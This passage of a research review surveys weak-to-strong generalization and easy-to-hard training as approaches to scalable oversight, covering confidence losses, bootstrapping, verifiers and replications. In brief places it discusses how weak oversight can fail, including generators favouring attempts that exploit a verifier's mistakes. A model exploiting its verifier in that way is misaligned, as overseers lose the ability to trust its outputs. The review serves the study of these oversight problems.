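If a student sometimes knows better than its supervisor, it may help to let it disagree. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and theirs has two parts:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(*f*, *f*ᵥᵥ) + α × CE(*f*, *f̂*)

Here *f* is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", *f*ᵥᵥ is the weak supervisor's probability, and *f̂* is *f* rounded to 1 or 0. CE is cross-entropy, which grows as the student's probability moves away from the target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. When α is zero, this is plain fine-tuning.

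The formula is equivalent to training on a single blended target, (1 − α) × *f*ᵥᵥ + α × *f̂*. Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student assigns it 0.8. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student's probability down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training raises the student's probability slightly.

Training a student on its own predictions from the start could reinforce whatever it happened to predict, so the weight on those predictions, α, begins at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. As a further safeguard, the cut-off for rounding the predictions to "yes" or "no" moves so that exactly half the examples in each batch come out as "yes". Half is the right proportion because the researchers had balanced the datasets. With unbalanced data, one would have to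 estimate the proportion from the weak labels. Adjusting the cut-off usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings. It is practical only when there are few possible answers.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, and on many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. OpenAI's announcement, by Burns and colleagues, places the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, although its supervisor was only at the level of GPT-2. The improvement looks smaller against a different baseline: according to the paper's introduction, plain fine-tuning already recovers about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4. At large gaps, cheating on when to stop training added 15 points of PGR over the honest rule with plain fine-tuning, but only about 5 with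 the confidence loss, as the loss's designers intended.

Small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. The loss helped little or did harm when the student was only a little stronger than the supervisor, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. According to the announcement, it "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

Other groups have since tried the method at smaller scales, with modest results:

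- EleutherAI used a model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to supervise one with 8 billion. The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another).
- *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight improvement with models from the GPT-2 series on a dataset about harmless responses. The researchers had to lower α to 0.2, because the loss is unstable with small batches.
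- Le and colleagues found that reward models trained with the loss could do well on new examples from the same dataset, but did unreliably on other datasets about the same kind of preference.

These replications do not refute the original result, because they did not really test its headline figure of 80%. EleutherAI estimates that computing power grows with the square of a model's size, so its two models would differ in computing power by a factor of about 250. The OpenAI models spanned a factor of ten million, and Burns and colleagues reported the large gains only for wide gaps. EleutherAI's researchers say they would have expected little effect at their scale, based on the original graph.

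### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Alignment researchers had for years discussed bootstrapping, the idea that people might supervise a model slightly more capable than themselves, which could then supervise a slightly better one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried it on chess puzzles, where plain fine-tuning did well when the gap between supervisor and student was small and badly when it was large. The weak supervisor labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which then labelled 50,000 new puzzles for the next. They used two intermediate model sizes before the final student. Bootstrapping raised PGR, most of all for the largest students. Accuracy also kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off without bootstrapping.

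In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues conjecture that this is because PGR on those tasks didn't fall as the gap widened, so splitting the gap into smaller steps didn't make each step easier. If they are right, bootstrapping is worth trying only where PGR falls as the gap widens, which researchers can check before building a chain of models.

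Later results on intermediate models are mixed. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that an intermediate model improved generalization when the final student was Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. By contrast, in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that every chain of intermediate teachers led to lower peak performance than learning directly from the smallest teacher.

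Bao and colleagues' training differs a great deal from the original. Their student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores each token, whereas the chess students learned from fixed labels. But the result was the same for every chain, even though the intermediate teachers were better at mathematics than the smallest one. They also found that when two teachers score equally well, the smaller one teaches better. A chain replaces a small teacher with a larger, higher-scoring one, and in their experiments the higher score didn't make up for the larger size. So bootstrapping can't be relied on even where the intermediate models are clearly more capable.

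### Generative fine-tuning for reward models

Neither of these methods helped with reward modelling. Burns and colleagues suspected that a pretrained model doesn't readily compare chatbot responses. They therefore added a stage, generative fine-tuning, in which the student learns to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations without seeing the ratings. The text includes the responses that people liked least, so in principle it doesn't reveal which ones they preferred.

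This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The extra stage also improves a model trained on ground truth, so the researchers gave it to the ceiling as well. They didn't give it to the supervisor in the main comparison, and that alone could raise PGR. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling 70%, for a PGR of 0.10. If the extra stage adds one point to both the student and the ceiling, PGR becomes 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18, though the student is still nine points below the ceiling. Burns and colleagues checked for this in an appendix by giving the extra stage to the supervisors too, and PGR still improved.

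Generative fine-tuning, combined with early stopping that cheated by using ground-truth labels, brought PGR on reward modelling to about 30 to 40%, comparable to the other tasks. Without the cheating, students still fell far short of the ceiling. People or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the student may also have learned from better text than a weak overseer could provide. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting responses only from weaker models in future.

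Many other methods failed or helped only in some cases. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when about 60% of the weak labels were right, but not when 70 to 80% were. Adding random noise to the labels, having the student rephrase the questions, and using several standard methods to limit how far a model changes during training didn't clearly improve results. Burns and colleagues didn't tune these methods carefully, so a later paper that gets one of them to work doesn't necessarily contradict their findings.

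### Why the design was easy to copy

The experiment needs two models of different ability and a dataset with known answers. Any such pair works, so a university group can use small open models where OpenAI used GPT-4. The experiment requires no human participants, so a new idea can be tested in hours. For example, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose their two models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* partly to keep each fine-tuning run under two hours.

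The task is just as easy to change, because the same three training runs work for almost any task a program can grade. Burns and colleagues also applied the design to image recognition. The result is always a single number, which makes it easy to present a new method as an improvement on an old one. There were also many methods to try, because researchers had spent years on the related problem of training with unreliable labels. Burns and colleagues expected many of those methods to carry over.

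Burns and colleagues also offered a much faster version of the experiment, called linear probing, in which the researcher leaves the large model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its internal activity. The results are less accurate than with full fine-tuning, but the broad trends are similar. They first got positive results for both the confidence loss and bootstrapping this way.

OpenAI released code for the basic experiment, but other groups couldn't reproduce the original results exactly because the models and the ChatGPT preference data were private. Burns and colleagues named the 22 public language datasets they used but, for confidentiality, replaced the names in their graphs with randomly ordered numbers. Other teams can run the experiment on any of these datasets, but they can't look up how OpenAI's models scored on a particular one.

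## Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

In easy-to-hard experiments, the labels cover only easy problems but are all correct, so the student can't learn a supervisor's mistakes. It can still fail by learning a rule that works only on easy problems, such as picking whichever answer sounds familiar.

### Chess puzzles and their ratings

Burns and colleagues tried this design in an appendix to their 2023 paper and got a discouraging result on chess puzzles. The website Lichess gives puzzles Elo ratings, as it does players, by treating each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle. The researchers fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cut-off, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and counted puzzles above 2000 as hard. Across the whole test set, the fine-tuned models beat the zero-shot baseline (the same models without puzzle training). The improvement often extended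 to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well above the training range. But on the hard puzzles, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse.

The language datasets had no difficulty ratings, so the researchers used models to measure difficulty. They rated each question by the size of the smallest model that answered it correctly, provided that every larger model did too. They then trained models on equal-sized sets of correctly labelled questions, each set with a different limit on difficulty. Allowing harder questions generally raised accuracy, so correct labels alone don't fully make up for a lack of hard questions. Large models still often did well after training only on easy questions.

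They also had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier. Its rankings matched human difficulty levels fairly well on competition mathematics but not on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for a small model.

### What counts as hard

Hase and colleagues studied the question with public datasets and open models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

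| Dataset | Questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | US school science, multiple choice | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | Exam questions, multiple choice | High school | College |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no trivia that requires combining facts | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps |

They also sorted questions by an expert's difficulty rating, the type of thinking required, the length of the question and the length of the answer. A seventh measure was how little confidence several smaller models had in the correct answer. Llama did worse on the harder questions by almost every measure, so the measures do track difficulty to some extent. But they correlated only weakly with one another. For example, a question that counts as hard because it is at an eighth-grade level may be short and easy for a small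 model.

Their score is the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) ÷ (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the data the model learned from, and "unsupervised" means the model saw no examples. Suppose the model scores 50% with no examples, 58% after learning from easy ones and 60% after learning from hard ones. SGR is then (58 − 50) ÷ (60 − 50), or 80%.

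In the main experiments, the model learned from eight or ten solved examples in its prompt. SGR was between 70% and 100% for every human measure of hardness tested. On MMLU, it was close to 100% for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The averages are impressive, but most of them are very uncertain.

| Dataset and measure | SGR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 96% | 86% to 106% |
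| ARC, type of thinking | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| ARC, expert rating | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| MMLU, high school or college | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| GSM8K, number of steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |
| StrategyQA, number of facts | 72% | −21% to 165% |

Like PGR, SGR magnifies noise when it divides by a small gap. On MMLU as a whole, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 56.8%. The interval between "easy" and "hard" is narrowest for ARC's school grades, where they are only a few years apart.

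On GSM8K, SGR can be high just because the score without examples is so low. Llama scored 4.8% with no examples and 56.2% with eight, so almost any sensible examples would recover a large share of the gap. If a model scored 5% with no examples, 25% with easy ones and 30% with hard ones, SGR would be 80%, even though the hard examples were clearly better.

SGR fell as the gap in difficulty widened. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones, though even the third-grade examples helped a remarkable amount.

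Training on easy data can even work better than training on hard data, because people make more mistakes when they label hard questions. Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions would have twice the error rate of easy ones. On MMLU, once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy questions gave higher accuracy on hard questions than training on hard ones did. Such error rates are realistic, since experts score at most 72% on GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. Easy data also gave better results more often than not when hard labels cost twice as much and the budget was fixed. Overseers with limited time might therefore do better to label only the cases they are sure of.

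### Does this make oversight easier?

Hase and colleagues conclude that scalable oversight "may be easier than previously thought". They suggest that the model already has the knowledge from pretraining, and that easy examples get it to answer truthfully however hard the question is. To test whether the examples merely show the model what an answer should look like, they wrote trivially simple questions in the same format for MMLU and StrategyQA. Accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples even though the format stayed the same, which counts against that explanation.

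Memorization is harder to rule out. If Llama had seen the college questions and their answers in pretraining, a few easy examples might be enough for it to recite them, and SGR would be near 100% without any generalization. Hase and colleagues couldn't exclude this for any of their four datasets. Qwen-72B, another model they tested, appears to have been trained on StrategyQA.

The range of difficulty is also narrow compared with the problem of overseeing AI on questions people can't answer. Third grade to college is a wide range for people, but they can answer every question in it, since scoring the model requires known answers. Hase and colleagues say their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. The datasets were also tidy in ways that real ones may not be, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that earlier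 easy-to-hard tests may have been overoptimistic for that reason.

A failure would also be difficult to notice in real use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests splitting a hard task into parts that people can evaluate, and using those evaluations to check whether a model has generalized from its training tasks. It adds that nobody knows whether such protocols work on open-ended research.

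### Why SGR and PGR can't be compared

An SGR of 80% is not directly comparable to the PGR of 20 to 50% that Burns and colleagues often got from plain fine-tuning, because the two scores use different reference points. PGR measures progress from the weak supervisor's score, while SGR measures it from the strong model's own score before it has seen any examples. Hase and colleagues chose this baseline because a strong model with no training can greatly outperform a weak one with training. The upper reference point for SGR is a model that learned from hard examples, whereas for PGR it is a strong model that learned from the full mixture.

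In a weak-to-strong experiment that reports a zero-shot baseline, it is possible to move the starting point. Let *r* be the share of PGR's gap that the strong model closes with no training at all. Then

score from the zero-shot baseline = (PGR − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, a PGR of 0.5 becomes zero, because the training added nothing. Easy-to-hard results can't be converted this way, because the experiment has no weak supervisor whose score could go into the formula.

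Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) use neither score in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. Some of their models trained only on easy problems beat models trained on every level of difficulty, so the performance of the latter, usually treated as the ceiling, was not an upper limit.

### Training a verifier on easy problems

Sun and colleagues doubted that a model trained to write solutions to easy problems would write good solutions to hard ones. They hoped that a verifier, a reward model that judges whether a solution is correct, would generalize better to hard problems. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy.

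1. Fine-tune a generator on worked solutions to the easy problems.
2. Train a verifier on solutions to the easy problems, with labels for whether each step is right, whether the final answer is right, or both.
3. Let the generator attempt the hard problems, for which it has only the questions.
4. Use the verifier's scores to choose among many attempts, or as the reward for further training of the generator.

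The best way to choose among attempts was a weighted vote, in which each attempt counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the verifier's score. One level 5 problem asks how far a robot travels in 90 seconds if it covers a kilometre in 2.5 hours. Of the generator's attempts, 139 mixed up the units and answered 36 metres, while 99 gave the correct answer of 10, so a simple majority vote picks the wrong answer. The verifier's scores totalled 23.7 for the attempts that answered 10 and 11.3 for those that answered 36, so the weighted vote picks the correct one.

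With 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5% this way across all five difficulty levels. The advantage over a simple majority vote was larger on the hard levels than on the easy ones, which is the best evidence that the verifier carried over to harder problems.

Training on easy problems also worked for programming. A generator trained only on introductory problems solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with one attempt each, and 10.7% when a verifier, also trained only on introductory problems, chose among 16 attempts. A generator trained on problems of all difficulties solved 5.0% without a verifier. On the 100 competition-level problems, choosing among 16 attempts raised the number solved from zero to three.

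The reinforcement-learning results are weaker than the headline suggests. These are accuracies for a 7-billion-parameter generator that learned from two different collections of solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath:

| Training, with labels for levels 1–3 only | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, fine-tuning only | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarding correct answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
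| Or on all problems, with the verifier | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| MetaMath, fine-tuning only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarding correct answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Or on all problems, with the verifier | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The 34.0% beats the previous best result of 33.0%, which came from a model trained with labels at every difficulty level. However, most of the improvement from training with the verifier came on easy problems. The accuracies imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard. On those, training with the verifier raised the generator's correct answers from 32 to 39 with PRM800K and from 39 to 42 with MetaMath, though a gain of three could easily be luck.

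It is also unclear whether the generator needed the verifier's guidance on hard problems. A different training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse solutions, reached exactly the same accuracies with MetaMath when it used the verifier only on easy problems. When Sun and colleagues added the hard problems to that method, accuracy on levels 4 and 5 fell to 10.7%.

There are still good reasons to expect a verifier to carry over to hard problems better than a generator. A generator has to find a whole path to the answer, and hard problems usually have longer paths with more places to go wrong. But the steps may be no harder than those in easy problems. For example, spotting a mix-up between hours and seconds takes about the same knowledge in a level 5 problem as in a level 2 problem. The verifier also doesn't have to judge every attempt correctly, as long as it scores good ones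 higher on average.

Some theory is consistent with this. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses reward models that take their scores from a language model's own probabilities. It proves that such a model can learn to verify answers, telling right ones from wrong ones, while its chance of generating a right answer grows only by a constant factor, so a tiny chance can stay tiny. The proof doesn't show that the ability to verify carries over from easy problems to hard ones.

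A verifier also can't choose a correct solution that the generator never writes. For many level 5 problems, Sun and colleagues found no correct attempt even in large samples. Taking the highest-scoring attempt worked less well than the weighted vote. They suspect that this method favors attempts that exploit the verifier's mistakes, a problem that would get worse with more optimization against the verifier.

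### A finer scale of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, directly challenge both of the early results. They took the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six datasets and estimated difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance if its ability is two units higher. The researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others.

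Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty to the training data, and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, accuracy often fell below the zero-shot baseline, whether the training data were easier or harder than the test data. This looks much closer to the chess result than to an SGR near 100%.

The comparison is not quite fair to Hase and colleagues, who used a model straight from pretraining. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models that developers had already taught to follow instructions, so easy examples had less unused ability to bring out. On ARC, almost no group of training questions produced any gain. The groups were also small, with ARC's 1,170 questions split into groups of 117. Fine-tuning every parameter of a model on so little data may itself harm performance, though that wouldn't explain why the results got worse as the difficulty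 gap grew.

The bigger disagreement is about what "easy" should mean. Kordi and colleagues found little connection between difficulty for models and difficulty for people. On MATH, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models. They conclude that earlier studies didn't properly separate easy from hard, since some questions that people find easy are very hard for models. This may well explain the high SGR scores. But human overseers will label whatever people find easy, so the mismatch helps them if those questions vary enough in difficulty for the model. This benefit may not last, because models are getting better at nearly everything people can check, and eventually the checkable problems may all be easy for models too.

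### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a model stops learning from problems that are too easy. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that do better than the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none is better than average, so there is nothing to reinforce.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, sorted GSM8K problems by how often each of three models already got them right, then trained the models on different tenths. Training on the easiest tenth raised accuracy by 3 to 15 points, and training on the hardest raised it by 34 to 39. For the smallest model, attempts at the easiest problems differed in under 4% of training steps, compared with 34% for the hardest. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 36.5 points from the easiest problems, nearly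 as much as the 40.3 it gained from the hardest. Only training on hard problems improved results on a much harder competition, and the improvement was one extra correct answer out of 15.

The "hard examples" are school mathematics problems that most adults could label, so despite the title, this is not very bad news for oversight. Problems can also be too hard. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the best results with medium difficulty, while training only on hard problems lowered average scores by 1 to 11 points. Both findings fit the explanation that a model learns most from problems it sometimes solves. Overseers will have trouble when a model reliably solves everything they can check, because correct answers to those problems will then teach it almost nothing.

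When there is something to learn, reinforcement learning seems to carry over to harder problems better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on simpler planning tasks and found improvement on more complex ones with every method except plain fine-tuning, the only method Kordi and colleagues tested. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did best. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), models that had practised on Rubik's Cubes with up to three scrambling turns could also solve cubes with four or five. Both papers tested small increases in difficulty, on tasks where the same procedure keeps working.

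*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested where generalization from easy to hard problems stops. The researchers generated mathematics problems at controlled levels of complexity and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on levels 1 and 2. On problems harder than those it had trained on, the model's accuracy rose by 53 points for logic puzzles but only 8 for geometry. For finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy rose from 6% to 10% at level 3 and stayed at 3% at level 5. Training on levels 1 to 4 didn't help at level 5 either, so the gap in difficulty can't be the only obstacle. The model may not have had the skill that easy examples were meant to draw out.

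Some of the test problems looked like the training problems but needed a different idea. For example, a model that had learned to find the roots of polynomials by trying candidates was tested on a polynomial that required a clever substitution. Training improved accuracy on the familiar kind of problem, but accuracy on the new kind stayed near zero in most cases. On matrix rank problems, the model had done unusually well on the new kind before training and did worse afterwards. Practice on easy problems had apparently strengthened a method that didn't work on the new ones.

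## Released code, standard datasets and open replications

Burns and colleagues released code with their results to make it easy for other researchers to start similar experiments. Several later papers use that code or code derived from it. But the release covers only part of the original paper, and some of its default settings differ from the paper's.

### What OpenAI released

The main script fine-tunes open models on yes-or-no questions. The user lists models in order of size, and the script trains each one on ground truth, then again on labels from itself and from every smaller model. It supports four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The five datasets cover science questions (SciQ), reading comprehension (BoolQ and CosmosQA), Amazon reviews, and Anthropic's records of which chatbot responses people preferred. Users can choose plain fine-tuning, the confidence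 loss, or a loss whose target multiplies the supervisor's probabilities by the student's. A separate module runs an image-recognition experiment.

Burns and colleagues warn that the code is "not well tested" and doesn't use the paper's exact settings. In their experience, it gives qualitatively similar results when the two models differ greatly in size and runs are repeated with several random seeds. But the first example in their instructions pairs the two smallest GPT-2 models, as does a tutorial on replicating experiments for newcomers to alignment research. In the tutorial, the supervisor scored 65.0%, the student 65.5% and the ceiling 69.9%, for a PGR of about 0.1. This shows that the code runs, but a half-point gain in a single run is very little evidence of weak-to-strong generalization.

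OpenAI kept its GPT-4-family models and the ChatGPT preference data private. Without the models, other groups lacked the huge range of compute over which the confidence loss had worked so well. They also lacked a set of models that, like OpenAI's, shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset and so differed mainly in size. When GPT-2 supervises Qwen, the two models may make different mistakes for reasons unrelated to size, because they were trained on different text.

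Most reuses left out the original reward-modelling task because they lacked the ChatGPT data. Anthropic's preference data could have replaced it, but the released code uses that data for a different task. In the paper, a reward model scores two responses to the same message, and training compares the scores. In the released code, the model sees one conversation and predicts whether it contains the response that people preferred. The preferred response may only be the less bad of the two, so even an excellent model can't predict this reliably without seeing the other. This probably lowers the ceiling and narrows the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling, which is the denominator of PGR.

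The chess puzzles are public, but the release has no code for using them, for bootstrapping or for generative fine-tuning. Anyone who starts from the main script will therefore be working on the kind of task where weak supervision had looked most promising.

### How the settings differ

| Setting | Original paper, language tasks | OpenAI's released code | EleutherAI's replication |
|---|---|---|---|
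| Models | GPT-4 family | GPT-2 and Qwen | Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B |
| Datasets | 22 | 5 | 25 |
| Score | Accuracy | Accuracy | ROC AUC |
| Passes through the data | Up to 2 | 2 | Up to 3 |
| Early stopping | Based on held-out weak labels | None | Based on held-out weak labels |
| Full weight on the student's own answer (α) | 0.75 for the largest students, 0.5 for others | 0.5 | 0.5 |

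The most important omission from the released code is early stopping. The figures that Burns and colleagues reported for the language tasks imply that early stopping based on weak labels adds roughly 5 points of PGR over plain fine-tuning. If a new method works by reducing overfitting, early stopping may have given some of the same improvement over the released baseline.

The released code also differs from the paper in its confidence loss. In the paper, the weight α rises steadily, but in the code it reaches only a tenth of its full value over the first tenth of training, then jumps to full value in one step. This looks like a mistake, because dividing by the length of the warm-up would have produced a smooth rise. The effect on results may be small, but a group that uses the loss as released is testing a slightly different method.

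Even the image results don't exactly match the paper's. The maintainers list 61.9% and 66.6% for their two students, compared with 60.7% and 64.2% in the paper. They caution that randomness may prevent exact reproduction.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI built its code partly on OpenAI's but restored early stopping and ran all 22 of the paper's language datasets. It ran SciQ in two versions, with and without the supporting evidence, and added two more datasets, for a total of 25. To save memory, it trained the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

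EleutherAI also scored the models by ROC AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A student that ranks the examples well but labels far too many of them "yes" can have a high AUC and poor accuracy. EleutherAI's PGRs are therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

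The four datasets that EleutherAI excluded were OpenBookQA and three about ethics. All three models scored above 0.999 on them, which is suspiciously high for a supervisor with half a billion parameters. Something in the format of the questions may have revealed the answers, though EleutherAI doesn't raise this possibility.

PGR was positive on all 21 other datasets. This is good evidence that the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models. EleutherAI used the confidence loss by default, but it made so little difference that plain fine-tuning would probably have given similar results.

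EleutherAI then tried to improve on the basic result, mostly without success:

- **Relabelling.** If the student is better than its supervisor, it can relabel its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model can learn from the improved labels. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement.
- **Other losses.** One rewarded the student for being confident in general. Another trained it only on examples about which it was still unsure. Neither was convincingly better than plain fine-tuning.
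- **Probes.** EleutherAI trained simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activity, using the weak labels. It tried their predictions as answers, as replacement labels for the student, and as a way to find and discard the most doubtful tenth of the training data. All three did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, though probes occasionally beat the student on a particular dataset.

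The confidence loss came closest to helping. It won on 16 of 21 datasets, and if it made no difference, it would win on at least that many only about 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI's two tests, which also account for the size of each difference, found no significant effect. The confidence loss probably often helps slightly and sometimes does more substantial harm.

EleutherAI cautions that larger models might give different results, since the loss also had little effect at this scale in OpenAI's experiments. The comparison of scales is rough because EleutherAI had to assume that GPT-4 has around 2 trillion parameters.

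It also suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That would explain why so many alternatives failed, but EleutherAI may instead have tried the wrong ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) later followed EleutherAI's setup with 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original datasets. Its average accuracies imply a PGR of about 0.46, so students still fell well short of models trained on ground truth. Some of that shortfall may be because the models trained on ground truth learned new things from the correct labels, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

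### Adding some good labels

EleutherAI also argued that anyone relying on weak-to-strong generalization would need a validation set with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision, to confirm that the model had generalized as intended. But if such labels exist, developers could also train on some of them.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, explored this option for EleutherAI with the same two models and a subset of the datasets. They gave each correct label a notional price of $1 and each weak label a price of 10 cents. The strong model trained on the weak labels first, then on the correct ones. These are the best results they found within each budget, averaged over three datasets:

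| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a very small budget, only correct labels on a large one, and a mixture in between. The original design can't test this, because its student is trained only on weak labels. The confidence loss again didn't improve accuracy, which was equal to or a point below that of ordinary training at every budget in the table. Putting two examples in the prompt during training raised accuracy by up to five points.

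Mallen and Belrose treat oversight as a problem of cost, which is reasonable for tasks that experts can judge at great expense. This approach doesn't help when nobody can supply a correct label, the case the weak-to-strong design was meant to represent.

### What later papers inherit

Other groups took their settings directly from OpenAI's code. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (November 2025) uses the default training settings, with up to 20,000 examples split in half and two passes through the data. Its strong model is Qwen-14B, and its supervisors are GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. The released code supports all three models, which were between two and six years old when the paper came out.

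Later papers also seem to take datasets from the released code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) includes Amazon reviews and Anthropic's preference data. Neither is among the 22 datasets listed in the original paper, but both are in the released code under the names the later paper uses.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tests an unusually wide range of supervisors, 28 in all, but takes its learning rates from OpenAI's code. A learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. A comment in the code describes the rates as "not particularly tuned", and they were chosen for GPT-2 and Qwen, while the 28 supervisors come from many other families. If the shared rates suit some families better than others, models from those families will make better supervisors for a reason unrelated to what they learned in pretraining.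 Mallen and Belrose instead chose a separate rate for each model after trying it on two datasets.

Some inherited choices come from the paper itself, and these can make weak supervision look easier than it would be in practice.

With balanced yes-or-no questions, the student only has to recognize a right answer, not produce one, and "yes" is correct about half the time. Dangerous behavior, by contrast, is usually rare. Suppose that 1% of an AI's changes to a program contain a security hole and the weak supervisor flags 10%. The confidence loss in the released code takes its cut-off from the supervisor's labels, so it would push the student towards flagging about 10% as well. The version in the paper assumes an even split, so it would push the student towards flagging half of the changes.

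A different problem with public benchmarks is that strong models may need hardly any supervision to do well on them. On MMLU questions, Mallen and Belrose got 92% accuracy from GPT-4o mini after fine-tuning it on ten correctly labelled examples, the fewest OpenAI's service accepts. They note that pretraining data cover most of the abilities that current language benchmarks test. This makes it easier for weak labels to elicit those abilities, and harder to tell whether weak labels could also elicit knowledge that people had never written down.

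Soft labels, which give the supervisor's probabilities instead of a plain yes or no, probably help too. If the supervisor wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 55%, the soft label moves the student only slightly toward the wrong answer, while a plain "yes" would count as much as any other label. Human raters usually just pick an answer, so a student trained on their labels might not get this extra information. The advantage disappears if the supervisor is confident when it is wrong.

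### Shared setups that changed the task

Some groups kept the weak supervisor but dropped the yes-or-no format. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) has models choose among all the options on three benchmarks and write out full solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Guessing is much less likely to succeed, and two models can give different wrong answers. The correct answers are still available, so PGR is still meaningful.

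Other papers work with preferences and open-ended responses. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) follows earlier work in pairing models from the same family, a weak one with 3 billion parameters and a strong one with 7 or 8 billion. It trains the weak model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, then uses that model to provide training responses for the strong one. One of its metrics is the strong model's win rate on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the responses.

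This is closer to how developers train assistants, but it loses several features of the original design. Both models have already learned to follow instructions, so the strong one has already benefited from better supervision than the weak one can provide. The gap in size is also small. The judge may introduce errors too, since Goel and colleagues found that language models favor responses from models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. Researchers also can't convert a win rate into a PGR unless they train another copy of the strong model on better supervision to serve as the ceiling.

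Anthropic's Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher project returned to yes-or-no questions in 2026, but its tasks are judging chat responses and checking mathematics and code. It also includes a carefully prompted zero-shot baseline.

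## The weak-to-strong design in vision, reward models, harmlessness and agents

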